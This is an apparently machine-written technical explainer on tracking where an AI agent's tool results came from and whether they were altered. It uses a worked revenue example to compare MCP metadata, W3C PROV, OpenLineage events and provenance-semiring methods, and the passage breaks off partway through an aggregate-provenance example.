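# Recording where an AI agent's tool data came from and whether it was altered

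## What does an agent need to know about where a tool's data came from?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task by requesting actions and using the results to produce its next output. Many of these actions are tool calls. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query, a web search or a calculation, and a tool call is a request to run that function with particular arguments, such as a city name or a date range. The data the tool returns is the tool result.

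A program called the host runs the model, calls the tools and assembles the context, which is the text and other input that the model reads when it produces its next output. A tool result reaches the model only if the host puts it into the context, and only in the form that the host gives it.

Hosts and tools also need a shared message format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that hosts use to call tools on servers. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, presents it as a single standard to replace the custom connections that developers would otherwise build for each data source. MCP is now common. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, though this figure counts downloads, not users.

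The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host that runs one client for each server. Each server provides access to a file store, a database or an outside service. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends the tool's name and arguments, and the server replies with one or more items of content (text, images, audio, links), optionally a structured value, and a flag for calls that failed. Optional annotations can specify the intended audience, a priority and a modification time. There is no standard result field for the upstream source, meaning the database, website or sensor the tool took its data from. A server can add a link or its own metadata, but the protocol doesn't require it to.

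### The path of a revenue figure

Suppose that an agent is drafting a quarterly report and needs the revenue of one sales region. It calls a revenue tool with the region and the quarter as arguments, and receives 41.8 million euros. Behind that figure stand three ledgers. Two are in euros and hold 14.3 million and 10.5 million. The third holds 20.0 million dollars, which the tool converts at an illustrative rate of 0.85 euros to the dollar:

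14.3 + 10.5 + (20.0 × 0.85) = 14.3 + 10.5 + 17.0 = 41.8

In MCP's format, the core of the tool result could look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "{\"revenue_eur_millions\": 41.8}" }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "revenue_eur_millions": 41.8 },
  "isError": false
}
```

The figure starts at the upstream sources, here the three ledgers and an exchange-rate service. An accountant may post a late correction to a ledger, or the rate service may supply a wrong rate. The people who run those systems can find out about either, and so can the tool's operator if the tool keeps a copy of the inputs it used.

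The tool server then turns "this region, this quarter" into a database query, which can pick the wrong quarter, leave out a ledger or go to the wrong database. Anyone who can see the query and the server's connection settings could spot these errors. That is usually the tool's operator and the database administrator, not the host.

The tool server then adds, converts and rounds. A bug might apply the exchange rate twice or report thousands as millions. The operator can check the code and the server's logs, but the output doesn't include the inputs. Someone who sees only 41.8 can't work out the three ledger amounts and the exchange rate behind it, because many combinations would give the same result.

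On its way back, the result passes through a gateway, an intermediary between client and server that companies use to control traffic. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post for the July 2026 version describes gateways that route and authorise calls from two message headers, without parsing the body. Such a gateway doesn't need to read or change the figure. But if the encrypted connection ends at the gateway, the gateway can read the result and can alter it, either through a bug or because an attacker controls the gateway. Detecting the change requires comparing what left the server with what reached the host, which neither end can do alone.

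The host may then shorten the result, reformat it or combine it with results from other servers before adding it to the model's context. The host's operator can reconstruct this step if the host logs both the result as it arrived and the text that the model received. By design, the Model Context Protocol gives only the host access to the full conversation. This is good for privacy, but it prevents the server's operator from reconstructing the step or finding out which number the model finally read.

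The model's context contains the figure alongside instructions, earlier results and the model's own previous output. The model can still copy the figure wrongly or attribute it to the wrong region. The host has both the model's input and its output, so it could compare them.

### Three faults

Three faults on this path will serve to compare methods of keeping records.

Fault A occurs at the gateway. The tool server computes 41.8 and sends it, and the gateway changes it to 48.1.

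Fault B occurs upstream of the tool, which computes correctly from a wrong input. The rate service supplies 0.95 instead of 0.85, so the tool converts the dollar ledger to 19.0 million euros and gets a total of 43.8 million.

Fault C occurs at the query. A leftover setting makes the tool read a test database, which holds invented or outdated entries that developers use to try out software. The tool returns a plausible figure, such as 39.6.

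| Case | Database | Rate used | Tool server sent | Host received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | live | 0.85 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Fault A | live | 0.85 | 41.8 | 48.1 |
| Fault B | live | 0.95 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Fault C | test | 0.85 | 39.6 | 39.6 |

The model receives only one figure from the last column. All four figures are ordinary revenue for a region of this size. A model that also had last quarter's figure might flag 48.1, which is about 15 per cent above the correct value, as a large rise. But regions sometimes grow by 15 per cent, and fault B changes the figure by less than 5 per cent. Calling the tool again does not help while the cause persists, because the same gateway, rate service or setting produces the same error.

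The rest of the message adds little. The failure flag is false in every row because every call completed. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients validate a structured result against the tool's declared output format. That check would reject a word where the format calls for a number, but it accepts 48.1. A server that follows the specification also sends the same value as text, so the host could catch a mismatch if a careless gateway altered only one copy, but not if the gateway altered both.

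Servers should also attach their own name and version to each result. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that this identity is self-reported, that the protocol does not verify it, and that nobody should base security decisions on it. Verifying it would not solve the problem here, because the server's name is correct in all four rows. The same document reserves a metadata field for a trace identifier, which engineers can use to match a call with log entries elsewhere. Investigators can use the identifier to find any surviving evidence, but it contains no information about ledgers or rates.

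Whether this matters depends on what the agent does with the figure. If the company pays a regional bonus once revenue passes 43 million euros, an agent handling the payment would wrongly pay it under faults A and B. Under fault C, it would correctly withhold the bonus, but it would base that decision on invented data.

### Provenance, integrity, authenticity and truth

Four things can fail separately, but the terms "bad data" and "verified data" don't distinguish between them. People often call all three faults "bad data", and a vendor may offer "verified data" as the cure.

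Data has integrity if it has not changed since a stated moment. Under fault A, the figure 48.1 lacks integrity if that moment is when the tool server sends the figure, but has integrity if it is when the host receives it. Under faults B and C, nothing changes after the server sends its result, so an integrity check from that moment would pass.

Data is authentic if it comes from the party named as its origin, so its authenticity depends on which party is named. In Fault C, the figure 39.6 is authentic as a statement by the revenue tool, which produced it, but not as a figure from the live ledgers.

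Provenance is a record of the sources, processes and parties that produced a piece of data. Lineage, one part of provenance, identifies the input data used to compute an output. Unlike the other properties, provenance is a record, so it can be missing, incomplete or wrong whether or not the data itself has a fault. An accurate record would include the name of the test database under fault C and the rate of 0.95 under fault B, but somebody would still have to recognise that the rate is wrong.

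Truth here means that the region really earned 41.8 million euros. The other three, even together, don't guarantee it. Under fault B, the figure can arrive unchanged from the right server, with a complete and accurate record of how it was produced, and still be two million euros too high. A correct figure can also arrive with no record, which leaves the agent unable to show that it is right.

So the agent needs different information for each fault. For fault A, it needs to know whether the number in its context is the one the tool server sent. For fault B, it needs the exchange rate and the name of the service that supplied it. For fault C, it needs the identity of the database.

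### What a record of the call should contain

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do and the evidence they act on. Its central idea is execution provenance, a graph of an agent's run. The nodes are either content, such as documents and tool outputs, or events, such as tool calls, and the links show how they relate. A plain log often holds a call and its result in a single entry. The graph gives them separate nodes because a call is an event at a particular time, while its output is content that an agent can use, contradict or misread in a later step.

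For a tool call, they list five things to record: the tool selected, its schema (the declared format of its inputs and outputs), the argument values, the result, and the downstream consumers (whatever later used the result). In the revenue example, the tool is the revenue tool, the schema specifies one number in millions of euros, the arguments are the region and quarter, the result is 41.8, and the downstream consumers are the sentence in the report and the bonus payment. They would also record what they call trust metadata, which includes timestamps, the identity of the parties, how trustworthy each source is, and the permissions that applied.

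If only the host keeps such a record, it would not reveal fault A. The result field would accurately show the 48.1 that the host received, even though that figure is wrong. Only a second record, made at the tool server, would expose the difference.

Faults B and C require information from further upstream. Wang and colleagues want the record to join sources, arguments, outputs and consumers in one chain. For the revenue figure, that chain has to include the three ledger amounts, the rate, its supplier and the name of the database. The tool server handles all of these and the host receives none of them, so the server's operator has to supply that part of the record and the host has to rely on it. A server with a leftover test setting may well also have a hard-coded label, "source: live ledger", that appears whichever database it reads.

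According to the survey, the software that runs an agent can log directly that a call took place and what it returned. Whether an output changed a later decision is harder to establish, because that requires a rerun without the output or some other way of tracing its influence. Whether the output justified the decision is a judgement about content. The least reliable links are those that an agent merely declares, such as a citation it generates for its own claim. It seems reasonable to treat a tool's unsupported label about its own database with the same caution. The bonus shows the difference between influence and justification, since under fault A the figure 48.1 causes the payment but does not justify it.

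It also matters whether anyone could alter the record afterwards. The review distinguishes traces that are only logged from those that are tamper-evident or attested, and it found neither of the stronger guarantees in the descriptions of the systems it covered. This finding is limited because the collection was built by following citations from fifteen starting works, 17 of the 71 works are preprints without peer review, and a system may have protections that its description omits. If the finding does hold more widely, most agent records are only as trustworthy as the party that stores them. That is enough for an engineer debugging her own system but much less useful to an outside auditor. Even an attested record can contain a mistaken link, as the review notes, and attestation would not correct the wrong exchange rate in fault B.

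The W3C PROV data model, data-lineage tracking, C2PA content credentials, and hashes or signatures each cover part of a record of where data came from and whether it was altered. Their designers intended them for other software and human investigators, not for a language model, which has to read every field as tokens in the same context as its task.

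## How does W3C PROV describe the making of a tool result?

PROV is a general vocabulary for recording how something, such as a file, a chart or a single number, came to exist. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body for the web, published it in April 2013 as a family of documents. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the data model that the others build on.

Much of the PROV model comes from scientific computing. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) describes workflow engines, programs that run a chain of data-processing steps and record each one so that scientists can reproduce an experiment. In 2006, 17 research teams recorded the same small brain-imaging workflow, each with its own technology. Fourteen teams then tried to answer questions using records from several systems, and their discussions led to a shared model that preceded PROV. A tool call, like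 a workflow step, takes in data and produces other data, so PROV can describe it without new concepts.

### Entities, activities and agents

PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a ledger amount or a tool result. An activity, such as a tool call, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation, a running program or any other party that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. In this sense, the AI agent, the revenue tool, the department that operates the tool and the company that supplies the exchange rate are all agents.

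Six relations do most of the work. Their names are in the past tense because a PROV record describes what has happened.

| Relation | Connects | In the revenue example |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | activity to entity | the call read the exchange rate |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | entity to activity | the call produced the result |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | entity to earlier entity | the rate affected the result |
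| `wasAttributedTo` | entity to agent | the rate service supplied the rate |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | activity to agent | the revenue tool carried out the call |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | agent to agent | the tool worked for the finance department |

An activity can use something without its result deriving from it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, the revenue tool might open a fourth ledger, find that it belongs to another region and ignore it. PROV sets no test for derivation and leaves the decision to whoever writes the record.

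### The revenue figure in PROV-N

W3C's *PROV-N* (2013) defines PROV-N, a compact notation for human readers. In the record below, the prefix `prov:` marks names that W3C defines, and `ex:` marks names invented for this example. Two slashes begin a comment, and a hyphen marks an omitted element.

```
entity(ex:ledger1, [ prov:value="14.3", ex:unit="EUR million",
                     prov:location="live" ])     // fault C: "test"
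entity(ex:ledger2, [ prov:value="10.5", ex:unit="EUR million",
                     prov:location="live" ])     // fault C: "test"
entity(ex:ledger3, [ prov:value="20.0", ex:unit="USD million",
                     prov:location="live" ])     // fault C: "test"
entity(ex:rate,    [ prov:value="0.85",          // fault B: "0.95"
                     ex:unit="EUR per USD" ])
entity(ex:result,  [ prov:value="41.8", ex:unit="EUR million" ])

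activity(ex:call, 2026-10-05T09:30:00, 2026-10-05T09:30:02,
         [ ex:region="North", ex:quarter="2026-Q3" ])
used(ex:call, ex:ledger1, -)
used(ex:call, ex:ledger2, -)
used(ex:call, ex:ledger3, -)
used(ex:call, ex:rate, -, [ prov:role="exchange rate" ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:result, ex:call, 2026-10-05T09:30:02)

wasDerivedFrom(ex:result, ex:ledger1)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:result, ex:ledger2)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:result, ex:ledger3)
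wasDerivedFrom(ex:result, ex:rate)

agent(ex:revenue-tool, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:finance-dept, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])
agent(ex:rate-service, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:call, ex:revenue-tool, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:revenue-tool, ex:finance-dept, ex:call)
wasAttributedTo(ex:rate, ex:rate-service)
```

The five `entity` statements describe the data. Each starts with an identifier, followed by attributes in square brackets. `prov:value` holds the number, and `prov:location` holds a place, which can be a town or, as here, somewhere inside a computer system.

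The `activity` statement gives the call's start time, end time and two arguments. Four `used` statements list what the call read, and the role attribute identifies 0.85 as the exchange rate. The `wasGeneratedBy` statement gives the time when the result was complete. The four `wasDerivedFrom` statements add the claim that each of these inputs affected the result.

The last block lists the responsible parties. The tool is responsible for the call, the finance department keeps some responsibility for what the tool did on its behalf, and the rate service is responsible for the rate. PROV does not specify how much responsibility each party has.

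The record contains the inputs and the output but not the formula, so a reader can't recompute 41.8 without knowing that the tool converts the third ledger and adds the three amounts. The hyphen in the `wasAssociatedWith` statement marks the place for a plan, PROV's term for the steps an agent intended to follow. The tool's operator could name the program's version there.

Under fault B, `ex:rate` has the value 0.95 and `ex:result` has 43.8. Someone who knows the day's exchange rate can find the error in one line and see which company supplied the rate. Under fault C, the three ledger entities have the location "test" and invented amounts that produce 39.6. As with the hard-coded label described earlier, the location is useful only if the tool reads it from its actual database connection.

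This record doesn't show Fault A because the tool server completes it before the gateway changes anything. The host could detect the change by comparing the record's 41.8 with the 48.1 it received, unless the gateway had also altered the record.

PROV doesn't require any of this detail. The following three lines also form an acceptable record:

```
entity(ex:result)
agent(ex:revenue-tool)
wasAttributedTo(ex:result, ex:revenue-tool)
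```

They state only that the revenue tool is responsible for the result, so they remain true under faults B and C. W3C leaves the level of detail to each application, so a server's operator can truthfully claim to support PROV without supplying anything that would help detect a wrong rate or the use of a test database.

### Bundles: who wrote the record

A PROV record also has an origin, and PROV uses bundles to describe it, which W3C calls the provenance of provenance. A bundle is a named set of PROV statements that is also an entity, so another statement can record who wrote it or when it was created.

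Bundles offer a way to record fault A, if the tool server and the host each keep a record of the same result:

```
bundle ex:server-record
  entity(ex:result, [ prov:value="41.8" ])
endBundle

bundle ex:host-record
  entity(ex:result, [ prov:value="48.1" ])
endBundle

entity(ex:server-record, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasAttributedTo(ex:server-record, ex:revenue-tool)
entity(ex:host-record, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
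wasAttributedTo(ex:host-record, ex:host)
```

An investigator who has both bundles can see that the value changed between the two parties. Both bundles must use the same identifier for the result, so the server has to send that identifier with the value. PROV has no rule for deciding which bundle to believe, and the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the gateway, the server or the host is at fault.

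When a bundle was created can also matter. In one of W3C's examples, a person records the creation of a report half an hour after it happened. A record of a tool call deserves more caution if someone wrote it hours later, perhaps after a complaint about the figure, than if the tool wrote it during the call.

### Formats, and a link in place of the record

Programs usually exchange PROV in other formats than PROV-N. W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) expresses the model in RDF, a standard that breaks information into statements of three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. Each statement is called a triple. In a common way of writing RDF, the link between the result and the rate becomes:

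```
ex:result prov:wasDerivedFrom ex:rate .
```

University of Southampton's *PROV-JSON* defines a version in JSON, the format of MCP messages. The same link looks like this:

```json
"wasDerivedFrom": {
  "_:d4": {
    "prov:generatedEntity": "ex:result",
    "prov:usedEntity": "ex:rate"
  }
}
```

PROV-JSON groups statements by type and indexes them by identifier, so a program can look up a statement without reading the whole record. Every relation therefore needs an identifier, even if it is only a placeholder such as `_:d4`. PROV-O and PROV-N are W3C Recommendations, which means the consortium endorses them as standards. PROV-JSON is a member submission that W3C has not endorsed, though it would be the easiest of the three to put in an MCP result's metadata.

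A server can also send the address of a provenance record instead of the record itself. *PROV-AQ* (Moreau, Hartig and colleagues, 2013) explains how to do this with ordinary web requests. A web server's response begins with headers, which are short lines of information about the response. PROV-AQ defines a link type called `has_provenance` for one of these headers. The header contains the record's address and, optionally, the identifier under which the record lists the requested data. The client can then fetch the record or ignore it. If no single address suits the data, the header can point to a service that the client can query for provenance.

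If the exchange-rate service followed PROV-AQ, the revenue tool would receive the header with the rate, but the AI agent's host would not, because the tool returns only its own result. The tool's developer would have to copy the header's link into that result, or have the tool write its own record and link to that. A PROV-AQ link could serve as a handle, which is a short identifier in the context that points to a full record elsewhere. This would keep the 21 statements above out of the message.

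The link has to lead to the record of this particular result. PROV-AQ gives the example of a weather page, whose content changes every day while its address stays the same. Similarly, a link to the provenance of "current revenue" could lead a month later to a record with different ledgers and a different rate.

### Extending PROV to prompts and tool calls

PROV has no special terms for language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), from the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories, adds them so that one graph can cover both an AI agent's actions and the scientific workflow around it.

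Their model treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and tool executions and language model calls as activities. A language model call uses a prompt and a description of the language model, including its name, provider and settings, and generates a response. When a tool execution depends on a language model call, PROV's `wasInformedBy` relation connects the two. Prompts, responses and scientific data are all entities, so a query can trace a decision back to the response behind it, then to the prompt, and then to the sensor reading in that prompt.

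Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, does the recording. A developer adds a decorator, a line above a Python function that adds behaviour to it, to each MCP tool. Whenever the tool runs, the decorator records its arguments and return value and associates the execution with an AI agent. A separate wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, the model's settings and, optionally, its response time. Flowcept streams these records to a central service, which combines them in a database while the workflow is still running.

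For the revenue tool, the decorator would record the region, the quarter and 41.8. It would not automatically record the rate, because the tool fetches it inside the function and it is neither an argument nor a return value. To expose faults B and C, the developer would have to move the rate lookup and the database query into separate functions and decorate those too, with the database name as an argument.

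This design handles Fault A better. If the tool server and the host both report to the same database, the graph contains 41.8 as the tool's output and 48.1 in the prompt. A query that compares the two would reveal the change. This would be practical where one organisation runs both the server and the host, but a company that buys its revenue tool from a vendor may not get the vendor's records.

Souza and colleagues tested PROV-AGENT on a workflow for printing metal parts. Sensors at the printer send data about each printed layer to a supercomputer, where a physics model scores the options for the next layers. An AI agent then chooses an option using GPT-4o, a language model running in the cloud. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early error can affect many later layers. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the example queries ran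 on a workflow that imitated the planned one.

The evaluation consists of five such queries, which trace a decision back to its first input, retrieve the options and response behind a decision, find the prompt behind a surprising decision, follow a decision's influence on later layers, and locate the origin and spread of erroneous data. They show that the graph can make these connections. The paper calls the evaluation preliminary and does not measure how much the recording slows the workflow, how long the queries take, or how often links in the graph are missing or wrong.

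The queries about errors also start from an error that someone has already found. The third query retrieves the prompt and the response after an investigator has identified a hallucination, an output that the model made up. In the revenue example, the investigator would need to suspect 43.8 before she could use the graph to find the rate.

### Rebuilding the graph from logs

Adding decorators requires access to the tool's code before the run. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with the ordinary log an agent leaves. Such a log lists events in time order, which doesn't show which later calls used which outputs. Two neighbouring calls may be unrelated, and another call may reuse a file from twenty steps before.

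AgentTrails first looks for exact matches. It collects identifying strings, such as file names, storage identifiers and web addresses, from each tool's response and links the response to any later call whose arguments contain one of them. It then looks for weaker evidence, such as a value or column name that appears in both an earlier response and a later call, and stores these matches as candidates. Finally, a language model may propose changes to the graph, which the software accepts only if they refer to existing nodes, are consistent with the order of events and fit the graph's format. Readers can tell the three kinds of link apart, so they can trust an exact match more than a model's suggestion.

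If an agent passes 41.8 to a payment tool, AgentTrails could find the number in both the revenue result and the payment call, and propose a link from the result to the bonus. The link would only be a candidate, since the same number can appear twice by coincidence. AgentTrails may also miss the match if the agent rounds the number to 42. The method is much better at tracing how a tool result was used than how it was made, because the host's log lacks the ledgers, the rate and the name of the database.

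Wu and colleagues have marked the correct links by hand in ten logs, 234 links in all, to measure accuracy against. They call the early results promising but give no accuracy figures. Their demonstrations on a physics problem and on gene data produce readable graphs but do not show how many of the links are correct.

### How fast are the queries?

*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper by Aryan and Ekaputra, reports some measurements of speed and describes a small coding agent they built. The agent follows an explicit process diagram and records each action as RDF with PROV terms. It also records each action's status, such as "completed" or "blocked", and for a blocked action it adds the reason and the identifier of the policy that blocked it. PROV has no terms for refusals, so Aryan and Ekaputra use their own vocabulary for these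 fields.

Fixed queries over this graph answer three types of question. The authors ran each query 50 times on an ordinary workstation:

| Query | Example for the revenue agent | Median time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Which actions led to the bonus payment, and in what order? | 12.69 ms | 14.04 ms |
| Why not | Which policy blocked the payment? | 30.56 ms | 33.85 ms |
| Impact | Which other actions used this figure? | 12.85 ms | 13.97 ms |

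The agent took a median of about 4 to 5.5 seconds, depending on the retry settings, to repair a small Python project with failing tests, so the queries add very little time. But the largest graph file reported in the paper had 2,058 triples, and every run repeated the same task, so these times may not hold for a company's records of thousands of runs.

Aryan and Ekaputra plan to study whether the answers match what the agent did and whether they help developers find faults faster than text logs would, but they have not yet measured either. They acknowledge that the impact query has a more basic weakness, because it connects actions that used the same file or other item, whether or not one affected the other. For the revenue figure, it would list both a payment that depended on 48.1 and a backup job that only copied it.

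### How well does PROV fit tool results?

A PROV record contains claims by whoever wrote it. The model has standard attributes for a label, a location, a role, a type and a value, but none for a signature. Anyone can write a record stating that a figure came from a respected institution. The PROV-AQ note by Moreau and colleagues warns that a record may be neither authoritative nor correct, and that users must decide whether to trust the record separately from whether to trust the data it describes.

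PROV has rules for checking records, which *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) describes as a test for a consistent history. They can catch a record in which a tool used a rate before it was generated, but a false history can also be consistent. The record of fault B passes because the wrong rate existed before the call used it, and a record with a hard-coded "live" passes as well.

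PROV's flexibility about what details to record and where to put them causes trouble when a host uses tools from many suppliers. One server might put the database name in `prov:location`, another might use an attribute of its own, and a third might leave it out. PROV doesn't define attributes that others invent, so the host needs separate code for each supplier. W3C encourages communities to build specialised versions of the model, and MCP server developers could agree on one that requires the source, the query and any conversion rates. PROV-AGENT standardises the description of prompts and tool executions, but it doesn't require tools to disclose these inputs.

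PROV's origins also affect when people use it. A scientist reconstructs an experiment after it ends, but the agent with the bonus payment has to decide before paying. The query times above suggest that a check could be fast enough to run before the payment. The host could apply a fixed rule to the record, such as "stop unless every ledger has the location `live`", without showing the record to the model. This would catch fault C if the tool recorded its real connection. Catching fault B would require a second source for the rate, or at least a range of plausible values.

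Filling these gaps may not require replacing PROV. An operator can sign a bundle so that a host can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since, and PROV-AQ mentions digital signatures as one basis for trust. But the signature would be just as valid on a record with the wrong database name. Software can also reduce the bundle to a line or two for the model to read, but PROV has no standard for this summary, so its author has to guess which fields will matter. A summary that kept the database and dropped the exchange rate would reveal fault C but not fault B.

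## How does lineage tracking trace a value back to its inputs?

Lineage-tracking software works out a value's inputs from the query or program that computed it, whereas a PROV record lists the inputs its writer chose to include. Data engineers use the software to find the source of a wrong number, or to see which reports will break if they change a table.

Lineage has three levels of detail. Dataset lineage links whole tables or files, tracing the revenue figure to three ledger tables and a table of exchange rates. Column lineage also shows that the figure uses the `amount` column of each ledger and the `rate` column of the rate table. Row lineage identifies individual rows, such as ledger 3's row for this region and quarter. Dataset and column lineage usually follow from the text of the query, so they are the same for every region. Row lineage depends on what the tables contain when the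 query runs, so the software has to recompute it for each run.

### An OpenLineage event for the revenue query

OpenLineage is an open standard for collecting dataset and column lineage. Programs that process data send JSON messages, called events, to a service that stores them. A job is a repeatable task, such as the revenue query, and a run is one execution of it. Each run needs one `START` event and one closing event of type `COMPLETE`, `ABORT` or `FAIL`. An event identifies the job, the run, the time, the software that produced it and the version of the format. It can also list input and output datasets. Further details go into facets, which are named blocks of metadata attached to a job, a run or a dataset.

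This event describes the revenue query without a fault. The names are invented, and an ellipsis replaces each schema address.

```json
{
  "eventType": "COMPLETE",
  "eventTime": "2026-10-05T09:30:02Z",
  "producer": "urn:example:revenue-tool",
  "schemaURL": "...",
  "run": { "runId": "5f0c8e1a-7d34-4b92-9a6e-2c1b8f3d7e10" },
  "job": { "namespace": "finance-tools", "name": "revenue_by_region" },
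  "inputs": [
    { "namespace": "finance-live", "name": "ledger1" },
    { "namespace": "finance-live", "name": "ledger2" },
    { "namespace": "finance-live", "name": "ledger3" },
    { "namespace": "rate-service", "name": "usd_eur" }
  ],
  "outputs": [{
    "namespace": "tool-results",
    "name": "revenue_by_region",
    "facets": {
      "columnLineage": {
        "_producer": "urn:example:revenue-tool",
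        "_schemaURL": "...",
        "fields": {
          "revenue_eur_millions": {
            "inputFields": [
              { "namespace": "finance-live", "name": "ledger1", "field": "amount",
                "transformations": [{ "type": "DIRECT", "subtype": "AGGREGATION" }] },
              { "namespace": "finance-live", "name": "ledger2", "field": "amount",
                "transformations": [{ "type": "DIRECT", "subtype": "AGGREGATION" }] },
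              { "namespace": "finance-live", "name": "ledger3", "field": "amount",
                "transformations": [{ "type": "DIRECT", "subtype": "AGGREGATION" }] },
              { "namespace": "rate-service", "name": "usd_eur", "field": "rate",
                "transformations": [{ "type": "DIRECT", "subtype": "AGGREGATION" }] }
            ]
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

A namespace and a name together identify a dataset. The event treats the tool result as an output dataset, even though it is a single number. The `columnLineage` facet links that number to four input columns. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* defines an input as `DIRECT` if the output value derives from it, and `INDIRECT` if it only influences that value. A fuller event would list the region and quarter columns as `INDIRECT`, with the subtype `FILTER`, because the query uses them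 to select rows.

The subtype `AGGREGATION` means that the output combines values from several rows. The tool also multiplies ledger 3's amount by the rate, a step that would have the subtype `TRANSFORMATION` on its own. When a chain contains both, OpenLineage's integration for Spark, a data-processing engine, keeps only `AGGREGATION`. The event above follows that rule, so a reader can't tell from it that the tool converted a currency.

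The event contains no amounts or rate, so it is the same whether there is no fault, fault A or fault B. Fault C would change `finance-live` to `finance-test` if the software reads the namespace from the actual connection. The tool's operator could add a custom facet for the 0.95 rate, but other companies' software might not interpret it.

Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) explains that Presto, a SQL query engine, sends input, output and column lineage only in the closing event, once it has the final details of the query. That event goes to the lineage service, not to the agent's host. For the host to look it up before paying the bonus, the tool server would have to return the `runId` along with 41.8.

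### The 2026 specification and agents

When an event lists inputs and outputs separately, software that reads it can infer links that don't exist. *Toward More Precise Lineage* (Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues) gives the example of a job that reads tables A and B and writes tables C and D. A feeds C and B feeds D, but the software may assume that both inputs feed both outputs, which gives four links instead of two. The revenue query avoids this problem because it has only one output. If the same run also returned a headcount from a personnel table, the software could wrongly link that table to the revenue figure.

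They proposed facets that record each link explicitly, and OpenLineage's *1.53.0* (2026) added them to the specification on 1 September. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* gives the new facet precedence when it and the column lineage facet describe the same output. Producers can keep sending the older facet during the transition, which Obuchowski and colleagues expect to take years.

The release notes for 1.53.0 list no facet for agents, prompts or tool calls. AI Council's *Five years of OpenLineage* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, argues that agents need lineage because they increasingly make decisions about data, but the abstract describes no change to the format. Some developers already use the existing format for agents. Docs.rs' *arbit 0.17.0* documents a third-party security proxy that sits between AI agents and MCP servers and emits a run event for every tool call. Such a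 proxy can record that the agent called the revenue tool, but it cannot observe the ledgers behind the tool. To record those, the tool server would have to send its own event and link it to the proxy's.

An agent can also read lineage through a tool. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* describes an MCP server for the company's lineage service.

### Where-, why- and how-provenance

OpenLineage events usually trace data only to tables and columns. Database researchers have defined several kinds of provenance for single rows and values, including where-provenance and why-provenance, which Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan introduced in 2001.

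Where-provenance is the location from which a query copied a value. If the revenue tool returned the ledger amounts separately, the where-provenance of 14.3 would be one cell in ledger 1. The total of 41.8 has no where-provenance in this sense, because the tool computed it rather than copying it from a cell.

Why-provenance identifies the input rows that account for an output. For the revenue figure, these are one row from each ledger and the row with the exchange rate.

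How-provenance also records how the rows combine. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced it with an example in which two output rows both depend on input rows *r* and *s*. A plain list of contributors is the same for both. However, the query can compute the first output from *s* alone and the second from *r* alone. Their notation shows the difference:

```
first output:   2s² + rs
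second output:  2r² + rs
```

Multiplication marks rows used together, and addition marks alternatives. The first line therefore means that the query can reach the first output in three ways. Two of them use row *s* twice, and the third uses *r* and *s* together. To see what happens without row *r*, a program sets *r* to zero. The first expression becomes 2s², so its output remains, but the second becomes zero, so its output disappears. If the company no longer trusted the source of *r*, it could keep the first output but not the second.

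Papers define "why-provenance" differently. Green and colleagues use it for the plain list, {r, s}. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a set of alternative row sets. Under that definition the two outputs differ, because the first has {{s}, {r, s}} and the second has {{r}, {r, s}}. A buyer of a product with "why-provenance" should ask which version it provides.

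The symbols and their two operations form a semiring, a set in which addition and multiplication follow the rules of school algebra, including the roles of zero and one, but which need not allow subtraction or division. Other semirings replace the symbols with values such as the number of copies of a row, true or false, or a security clearance. Green and colleagues prove that, for queries built from basic operations such as selecting, joining and merging tables, substituting values into the expression gives the same result as running the query again on inputs with those values. A company can therefore store one expression and later use it to answer several questions.

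### A total with its sources attached

This notation does not work directly for totals. When a query has alternative ways to reach an output, removing one leaves the output intact, but removing one ledger from a total changes the number.

A database could store every total that might result from deleting rows. Three ledgers give seven totals, one for each combination with at least one ledger, and 20 entries give more than a million. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, avoid this growth by attaching a symbol to each amount inside the total. The revenue figure becomes:

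```
x1⊗14.3 + x2⊗10.5 + (x3·r)⊗17.0
```

The symbols x1, x2 and x3 stand for the ledger rows, and r for the exchange-rate row. The sign ⊗ pairs a symbol with an amount and leaves the calculation unfinished until someone replaces the symbol with a number. In the last term, x3·r shows that the 17.0 million depends on both the dollar ledger and the rate. The plus signs now add amounts, as in an ordinary sum.

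A one means that a row is present, a zero that it is absent, and a two that the query counted it twice:

```
all rows present:      1⊗14.3 + 1⊗10.5 + (1·1)⊗17.0 = 41.8
ledger 3 deleted:      1⊗14.3 + 1⊗10.5 + (0·1)⊗17.0 = 24.8
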